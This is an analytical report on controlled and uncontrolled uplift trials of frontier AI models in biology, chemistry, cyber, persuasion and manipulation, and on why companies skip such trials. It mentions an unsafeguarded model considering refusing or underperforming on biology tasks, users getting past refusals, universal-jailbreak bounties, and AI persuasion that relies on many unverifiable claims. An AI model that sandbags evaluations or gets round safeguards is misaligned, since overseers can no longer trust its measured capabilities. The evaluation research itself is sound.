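If 5% of PhD biologists could write a working protocol with Mythos Preview, there would still be a 54% chance that no one in the trial did. That chance falls below 5% only if the share exceeds about 22%. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that a third of PhD biologists could do it, but it can't rule out that one in ten could. The few who succeed may matter more to a risk assessment than the average result.

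Anthropic also had the model do the task alone, five times, with additional software tools. The five protocols it wrote averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those people wrote with the model's help. All five scored at or above the median for participants who used the model. With samples this small, the two results are practically equal, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from the model and that the biologists added little. A useful next study would test whether people with less training do equally well by handing the model the whole task.

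The trial can't settle that question. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and these participants had much more training. They also only wrote the protocol. Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out, since experts struggle with this work too.

### Trials without a control group

Anthropic uses the term "uplift trial" for some exercises in which every participant had access to the model. In one, which covered catastrophic biological scenarios, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to develop a plan using Mythos Preview. Outside experts then graded the plans and how much the model had helped. No plan scored high on both its chance of success and the model's contribution. The graders thought the results were consistent with those for earlier models.

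For Mythos 5, Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist, an operational expert and someone experienced with language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Because there was no control group, the exercise is weak evidence of uplift, though it is useful for judging whether such teams can produce a workable plan.

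The Mythos 5 evaluation included one controlled trial, in chemistry. Ten PhD chemists worked independently, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group, but the section on chemical results contains no scores for either group.

Three people make a very fragile baseline. If all ten plans were ranked from best to worst, the difference would reach the 5% significance level in a standard two-sided rank test only if the chemists with the model won at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings with the chemists without it. One unusually good chemist in the control group could erase the finding, and an unusually weak one could help create it. If Anthropic used "significant" to mean "large", three people are still too few to estimate how large the difference is.

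In another exercise without a control group, Anthropic had six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest evidence from any single evaluation that the model might be near the threshold for novel weapons.

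The conclusion is plausible, but six teams are too few to establish it. If specialists and generalists were equally good on average, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. If specialists were somewhat better, this would happen less often but still wouldn't be very surprising. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Together, the two rounds suggest that any remaining advantage for specialists on this task is small.

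Expert graders who read the finished plans also estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, whereas the teams using Mythos 5 took 16 hours. A control group of even a few teams working without AI would have shown whether that estimate was roughly right.

Most of these exercises used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, but Anthropic ran the first crop-disease exercise on the final version of Mythos 5. Anthropic did not directly compare the earlier and final versions of Mythos 5 but expected their dangerous abilities to be similar. It also noticed that the version without safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but it did not think this affected its conclusions.

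Anthropic doesn't run a trial for every model. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it says it may skip trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. The card describes no new comparison with participants who had only the internet. MCNAIR points out in a review that the company based most of its conclusion about novel weapons on red-teaming by experts and non-experts.

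Experts can disagree widely about how much uplift a model provides. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, the score for a model that provides nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

### Amazon's larger study

The largest developer study is by Amazon, a company outside the Index. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested what they call a pre-release frontier model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report 527 participants, although the group sizes in their results add up to 531. Most participants had a little relevant education, such as one college course, but no degree in the field. The nuclear group had no minimum education requirement.

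In each domain, one group planned an attack with the model and another planned with only a search engine and the internet. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Most groups had about 45 people. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether it had involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted a model as giving "material uplift" only if it improved both new plans and revised plans on at least one measure. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the measure's scale. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains.

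The study also contains the best direct evidence that grading a model's answers is a poor substitute for measuring uplift. The experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 69% of chemistry cases and 68% of radiological cases, but the model produced material uplift in only one of the two domains. Based on those ratings alone, the two domains would have seemed about equally worrying.

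The study's negative results are less conclusive than its size suggests. The study required two significant improvements after a strict correction, which makes false alarms rare but moderate effects easy to miss. In chemistry, the model improved the operational parts of revised plans, but no single measure met the full standard for both revised and new plans.

The study also had no group that spent a second day revising its plans without the model, so some of the improvement in the group that revised with it may have come from having more time. This is unlikely to have caused a false finding of material uplift, because the rule also required an improvement in plans written from scratch. But it makes the separate results for revised plans hard to interpret.

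Amazon used the results to change the model, adding training data aimed at the radiological problem and updating its content filters. In further testing with the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is the clearest case among these studies of a company measuring uplift, finding it in a particular area and reporting its response. No one carried out any of the plans, so the experts could only guess whether they would succeed.

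### A laboratory trial with industry funding

In almost all the studies above, participants went no further than a written plan. Anthropic has run a small wet-lab trial, but companies draw their main physical evidence from a much larger randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did laboratory work with or without language models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites preliminary results from it. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and paid for part of it. The forum's *Latest from the FMF* names Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, as its partner in funding a large wet-lab study of novices, which appears to be this trial.

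Panoplia has since changed its name to Active Site (METR, 2026), and the trial appears to be the 153-participant study that Active Site published in February 2026. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that AI gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the core tasks, although the results tended to favour the group with AI.

Google DeepMind used the trial as part of its case that Gemini 3 Pro would not give low- to medium-resourced attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm. The trial supports this only indirectly, because participants used an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also had models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It tested what novices could do with this mix of mid-2025 models, so it does not isolate the effect of any version of Gemini. Google DeepMind published its conclusion in November 2025 without any figures from the trial,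 and outsiders could not check the figures until the following year.

One company would struggle to justify an eight-week experiment for each model, whereas a shared trial lets several companies use the same control group. But sharing makes it harder to count which companies measure uplift, because all three had models in the trial and only Google DeepMind used it in a published decision about a particular model.

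### Manipulation

Google DeepMind is the only company in the Index that has tested its flagship model for manipulation in a study with human participants. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 in simulated scenarios about voter suppression and political polarisation, but without human participants. The Future of Life Institute found no manipulation tests by OpenAI for GPT-5.5.

In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than a comparison condition without generative AI. It was not significantly more manipulative than earlier models, and it stayed below the company's alert threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that the largest odds ratio for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.

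An odds ratio differs from U because it compares odds, p / (1 − p), rather than probabilities. An odds ratio of 3.6 means that the model multiplied the odds of people changing their minds by 3.6. If 20% of the control group changed their minds, the model would raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.9, so 47% of people would change their minds with the model and U would be 2.4. If 50% of the control group changed their minds, the share with the model would be 78% and U would be only 1.6. The odds ratio alone is therefore not enough to calculate how many additional people the model persuaded. The 3.6 is also the largest of several results, so it will tend to overstate the typical effect.

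Another difference from the biological trials is that the participants in these experiments are the people the model is used to influence, not the people it helps. A propagandist who hands the whole conversation to a chatbot would get roughly the effect Google DeepMind measures. But propagandists can already use human writers, advertisements and paid commenters, so to estimate uplift, researchers would have to compare the model with a campaign that used those tools for the same money and effort.

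## What have independent trials found?

Researchers outside the AI companies have also run controlled trials, most of them with far more participants than Anthropic's. In 2025, Google DeepMind cited preliminary results from one of these, Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the full results. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

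### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants. None had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main laboratory techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and to language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, without AI tools or AI-written search summaries. The models ran without safety classifiers.

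Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they tried to produce is not known to cause disease. The researchers told them only what to achieve. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could repeat a task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

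Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome as whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

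One fewer person succeeded on the main outcome in the group with models. That group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but the only statistically significant difference was in cell culture, and only among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. This result is only suggestive, because it was one of several comparisons and the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. People with models also completed cell culture about six days earlier.

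Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the group with AI models completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because anyone who gets stuck early also misses the later steps. In a statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

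### What the result rules out

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% succeeded without it. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

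After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single analysis. They estimated that models multiplied the success rate at a typical task by 1.42. If the analysis's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They estimated an 85.5% probability that models helped at all.

The upper limit makes a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase at a typical task, unlikely. The lower limit means the models may have made no difference, or even made people slightly less successful. Active Site concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right.

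The limit of 2.62 applies to a typical task, but small gains can compound over a whole project. If models multiplied success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 2.9. The trial showed no sign of this, perhaps because people with models were slightly less likely to finish the DNA assembly. The estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

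The estimate also applies only to these conditions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials, set anything up or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Someone working alone would face these obstacles, and a model might help with some of them. But a determined person could continue for longer than eight weeks, practise using AI and connect it to specialised software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

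### Where the advice went wrong

People disagreed about why the models had helped so little. Some thought the trial confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, while others thought models from mid-2025 were not good enough. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often suggested the wrong materials for DNA assembly. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But nobody had established how often such answers caused a participant to fail, and METR asked how researchers could find them in hundreds of pages of conversation.

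SecureBio and RAND attempted this for the DNA assembly task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports the results. Before the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them. These choices need no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks of the 60 people with models who had requested materials, and found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. In their last attempt, 27 of the others had used the wrong pieces and four had used the wrong method. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 completed the task, so the success rate for the practical work was 41%. The original analysis had implied a rate of 21%, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. It had counted 56 people as requesting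 the right pieces, although many of them had also requested wrong ones.

The 41% figure is probably somewhat too high for novices in general, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the reanalysis makes it much harder to attribute the trial's result to manual skill alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and cope better with poorly written prompts. The researchers suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but better advice does not by itself show that people would perform better, because a novice still has to ask a useful question, believe the answer and carry it out correctly.

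If a 2026 model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA assembly instead of 12. That would roughly double the success rate at this task, but about 35 people would still have failed at the practical work, and the other 25 would still have needed to grow cells and produce the virus. These counts cover only people who had models, so they don't measure uplift. Uplift would also depend on how many people in the internet group chose the wrong pieces, and on how much better that group would do with today's search tools.

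### Two smaller experiments

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that tested similar skills on a much smaller scale at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to insert a gene into bacteria and have the bacteria produce a protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the o1 group succeeded, compared with one in the internet-only group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

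These results are compatible with uplift but provide hardly any evidence for it. If four of the ten people would have succeeded on the first attempt with or without AI, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. Experts also offered help to anyone who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike.

The pilot was more useful for its observations. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could process video and sound, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment did not have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that researchers should focus on describing in detail how people succeed and fail, rather than on statistical significance. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports the case for detailed description, since the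 notebooks revealed an obstacle that did not show in the success rates. But without a large enough control group, researchers cannot tell how much of the success was due to the model.

RAND ran an earlier randomised experiment on planning biological attacks, with models from the summer of 2023. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, RAND assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet with a language model. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the experiment could have missed even a substantial difference, and the models are now too old for the result to be much evidence about present risks.

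### Fourfold accuracy on a computer

In the same month as the Active Site results, another study seemed to find the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

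The figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since the study describes the interval as one for an odds ratio. The study reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about a 3.5-fold increase in the success rate, the measure called U earlier. The effect is still large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison does not show that novices with AI are generally better virologists than experts.

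Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. Results from ten people may not generalise well to other novices. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which ordinary novices would lack.

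### When the person makes the result worse

Novices using models often scored lower than a model working alone. The table compares the two on five of the question sets. The figures for models alone on the virology test come from Hindustan Times and are for newer models than the novices used.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 55–61% (newer models) |
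| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) |

On the molecular biology test, novices would have nearly doubled their score by copying the best model's answers. But they did not know which model was best, and half of them reported being unsure when models gave different answers. Some of the gap between their score and the best model's therefore reflects the choice of model. On the human pathogen test, where the comparison is with the average model, there was almost no gap.

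Zhang and colleagues also suspect that people trusted the models too little. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify its answers, and those who deferred to it more tended to do better. Anthropic's virus-protocol trial showed a similar but much smaller difference. A novice may not know enough to check an answer well, and may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues think that conversation between people and models was especially useful on this test. But participants had internet access, and the researchers stopped collecting data for the test early after some participants found the questions online. This could also explain the result, so it is weak evidence that people add something of their own.

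Scale AI, whose researchers led the study, concludes that the risk depends on how people use models as well as on what the models can do. If so, users could quickly become more dangerous by learning to leave more of the work to the model.

### How both biology results can be true

The two biology studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain why their results differ. The narrow gap between their intervals means little, because the interval for laboratory tasks (0.74 to 2.62) is for a ratio of success rates, while the interval for questions and computing tasks (2.63 to 6.87) is for a ratio of odds.

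The studies differed mainly in what counted as success. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants usually succeeded once they had the correct answer, while those in the laboratory also had to keep cells alive, handle tiny amounts of liquid accurately and notice when something had gone wrong. A model can therefore greatly increase the number of people who know what to do in the laboratory without changing how many have the practical skill to do it.

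The baselines also left different amounts of room for improvement. In the Active Site trial, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect assistant could have raised the success rate by a factor of at most 1.8. The virology questions were designed to be hard to answer with a web search. But limited room for improvement cannot explain the result for the three core tasks together, since only 6.6% of people completed them without AI.

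One of Zhang and colleagues' tests suggests that models helped mainly by finding information. In a long virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, so the usual advantage of having a model disappeared. A missing instruction and some refusals by models make this result less reliable, but it fits the general pattern that novices gain most when they lack information a model has. Laboratory work also requires skills that are easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

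By mid-2025, models could greatly improve a novice's answers to difficult biology questions, but probably had only a modest effect on what the novice could produce in a laboratory. Neither study included a complete project, from obtaining materials to a finished product.

### Cyberattacks

Cybersecurity has no comparable laboratory barrier, yet chatbots did not help people much there either. The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test whether models help less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly divided 157 participants into equal groups with and without AI. Each participant attempted simulated attacks that took several steps to reach a final goal. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and included GPT-5, Claude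 Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most differences between people with and without access to AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with a technical background. The benefit for novices was largest in the early steps. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices enough basic skill or motivation to continue, but did not improve their performance equally at every step.

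Novices who finished a challenge with AI did so 2.2 times faster than those who finished without it. This difference was not significant either, and it is hard to interpret because it leaves out everyone who failed. For example, if AI lets weaker novices finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, the comparison will understate how much time AI saves the others.

The trial was a poor guide to current risks within a month of its publication. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run programs on a computer, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code solved every challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts without meaningful knowledge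 of cybersecurity and intervened only when a process got stuck.

The people giving the instructions were researchers and there was no control group, so this was not an uplift study. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, but this is untested. Still, the model's ability carries over to the user much more directly here than in biology, because the user only has to start the program and keep it running, not understand or carry out the attack. It is less certain that such attacks would work outside the test, because the simulated systems had no defenders who could notice an intruder and respond.

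Data from a hacking competition suggest that novices may not always benefit most from AI. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained considerably, while less skilled teams with AI did worse. But these were existing competition teams, and those that used AI may have differed from the others in many ways. The RAND trial is better evidence about novices because it assigned access at random.

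### Persuasion

AI working alone was more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people. The researchers, from the AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, compared several companies' models with the kind of people a campaign might otherwise hire.

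Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The table shows how far opinions moved compared with a chat about an unrelated subject.

| Persuader | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
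| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI, studied how the researchers had prompted it and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. Replacing the human persuader with AI, however, had a large effect. Researchers who tested only the coaching tool would have concluded that AI offers hardly any uplift in persuasion.

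When the researchers also limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI had made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, they could not determine which mattered more.

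In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence. This is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. But the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is much less certain than the finding that AI raised more money.

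Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A campaign would probably have to repeat the conversations to maintain the effect, and outside a paid study many people would not stay for a 14-minute political discussion.

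### What capability tests had missed

Experts were poor at predicting how well novices would do, with or without a model. In a survey linked to the Active Site trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. But cell culture was easier than the researchers had expected, even though people usually learn it from a mentor. These errors are a reason for caution when a company relies on experts to estimate how much its model would help a novice.

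The trials also showed that people use the same tools differently. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse, although many laboratory problems are visible. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

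Users may also misjudge what kind of help they are getting. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants most often rated explanations of concepts as the most useful help, and only 12% chose error detection. But when the researchers analysed the written answers, access to AI was associated with a large increase in the correction of major errors and no significant change in independent explanation. The size of the increase is very uncertain (the interval runs from about 6 to 67 percentage points), but the result suggests that asking people how a model helped them is not enough.

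Capability tests can measure how often a model refuses a request, but not how much a refusal slows a user down. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, though some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it. In RAND's cyberattack trial, half of the people with access to AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three further messages to get around them.

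## What reasons are there for not running uplift studies, and do they hold?

AI companies have published very little about why they don't run more uplift studies. The Future of Life Institute surveyed nine companies in April 2026, and five answered, but none of the questions concerned trials with human participants. One answer suggests that companies might have given their reasons if asked. When the institute asked whether developers had trained their newest model to excel at dangerous tasks before testing it, OpenAI replied that it had not done so for GPT-5.5. It explained that it considered testing a version without refusals appropriate for a model whose weights it does not release.

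### What companies and outsiders have said

Only Anthropic has given a direct reason. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it explained that it may skip trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Consistent with this, it ran a trial for Mythos Preview but not for Claude Opus 4.7, which it described as less capable.

The policy is reasonable for a model weaker than one the company has already tested. It is riskier for a series of models, each slightly better than the last, because the company could skip every trial and never measure the total change. It also relies on capability tests to show which models are at the frontier.

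Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it considers Gemini 3 Pro, not the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. This could explain why it did not repeat every assessment for 3.1 Pro, but the company did not mention human trials. Mistral objected to the Index more generally. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argued that businesses using its downloadable models can build in the safety controls they need.

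| Company | Reason for having no new trial of its flagship model | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May skip trials for models that do not advance the frontier | System card for Mythos 5.1 |
| Google DeepMind | No direct reason; does not count Gemini 3.1 Pro as a new flagship | Survey answer |
| OpenAI | None found | System card for GPT-5.5; survey answers |
| Meta | None found | Safety report on Muse Spark; survey answers |
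| Z.ai | None found; has not published a safety framework | Survey answers |
| Mistral | No direct reason; business users can add safety controls | Statement to Axios |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None found | Did not answer the survey |

Outsiders have suggested many more reasons. In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 news report in The Irish Times, specialists at SecureBio and RAND say the studies are expensive and slow and raise biosafety concerns. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, discusses models that change during a trial and results that stay unpublished for security or commercial reasons. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers have an incentive to under-report alarming results.

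The interviews mostly reflect the experience of researchers outside the AI companies. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, and 16 agreed to take part. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, though they tried repeatedly to recruit more. They think limits on what employees may disclose are a more likely reason than a lack of interest in uplift studies.

### If the safeguards go on anyway

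A trial is useful for a company's decisions only if some result would change what the company does. A company that uses precautionary classification has already taken the steps a bad result would call for, so a trial can look redundant. No company in the table has given this as its reason for skipping trials, though Anthropic's reason is similar.

A simple calculation shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model gives novices serious uplift, and it wants safeguards unless that chance is below 1%. It runs a trial that has an 80% chance of detecting serious uplift if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If the trial finds nothing, the chance of serious uplift is still

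(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

The company would therefore keep its safeguards whatever the trial's result. Three independent trials would all have to show no effect to bring the chance below 1%. A weaker trial would change the estimate even less. Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With the same false-alarm rate, a null result from such a trial would lower a 50% chance of an effect that size to about 40%.

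The argument holds only if safeguards do little harm compared with the harm they might prevent, but they also block legitimate work. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's Fable model passes most requests related to biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer for these subjects. If the burden on researchers made such restrictions worthwhile only when the chance of serious uplift exceeded 20%, a single trial that found no uplift would be enough to justify lifting them.

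### Decisions that still need an estimate

A company that is right to have safeguards still has to decide whether they are good enough. The average increase in malicious users' success rate is the share who get past the safeguards multiplied by the increase the unrestricted model gives them. If 5% get through and the model raises their success rate by 20 percentage points, it adds 100 successes per 10,000 attempts by malicious users. If it raises their success rate by only 0.2 points, it adds one. The same safeguards could be inadequate in the first case and acceptable in the second.

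Companies put considerable effort into estimating how easily people can get past their safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak (a single method of bypassing safeguards) that worked on all five of its biological test questions for GPT-5.5. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. These programmes help measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat, but not how much an attacker would gain by defeating them.

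Companies must also decide who can use a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have trusted-access programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that such programmes could build on the procedures pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous materials. This makes sense if the main danger comes from novices. But if trained biologists gain more from a model than novices do, a programme that admits people because of their qualifications will admit the users whose abilities the model increases most. A trial with separate results for novices and experts would help a company decide how much weight to give qualifications and how closely to monitor approved users.

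Real cases support the concern about qualified users. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic found it hard to tell what such users intended, and concluded that state actors of concern routinely evade its access controls.

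Releasing a model's weights is a harder decision still, because anyone who downloads them can train the model not to refuse, and the developer can't recall the copies. OpenAI seems to accept that this calls for more evidence. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had trained gpt-oss, whose weights it released, on biological and cybersecurity tasks to estimate the worst case. This shows what an attacker might get the model to do, but the developer would still need a human trial to measure how much more an attacker could achieve with the model than without it.

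A company also can't tell from a precautionary classification how close a model is to the next threshold. OpenAI has rated several successive models High in biology, but the rating doesn't show whether the latest model helps an expert more than the first did. Anthropic tried to address this question with human participants in its crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5. Precautionary classification is therefore a good reason not to repeat a trial whose only purpose is to decide whether a model needs safeguards, but a poor reason to stop measuring uplift altogether.

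### Months of work and weeks of access

Active Site's participants worked in the laboratory from June to August 2025, and the researchers published the full results in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had moved from o3 to GPT-5.2, and Google DeepMind had replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. The pace has not slowed since. After releasing GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI released at least four more models by November 2026 (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2), or about one every three months.

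The time available for outside testing before release is even shorter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks. An eight-week laboratory trial would not fit into that period, even without the time needed to recruit participants and analyse the results. A company that required such a trial for each model would have to delay every release by months.

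Shorter trials could fit into a release schedule. The planning exercises in Anthropic's virus trials and Amazon's study took a few days. Recruitment and grading take longer, but a company can recruit people and prepare the grading rubric before the model is ready. Lack of time is therefore a weak reason not to test important models with a planning exercise, though it is a strong reason not to test every model in a laboratory.

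A company may also have more time than its outside testers. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5.5 finished after its own staff had begun using the model widely. A trial could begin during this period of internal use, although the company might change the model again before release. Paskov and colleagues consider changes to a model during a study one of the problems most specific to language models, since a drug doesn't change halfway through its trial. One solution they report is to use a fixed version of the model throughout the study. A developer can do this much more easily than an outside researcher who depends on the developer's public service.

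A late result can still be useful. If a trial finds large uplift from an old model, the finding probably applies to that model's successors too, because they are usually at least as capable. A trial that finds no uplift goes out of date much faster, as RAND's cyberattack trial did within a month of publication.

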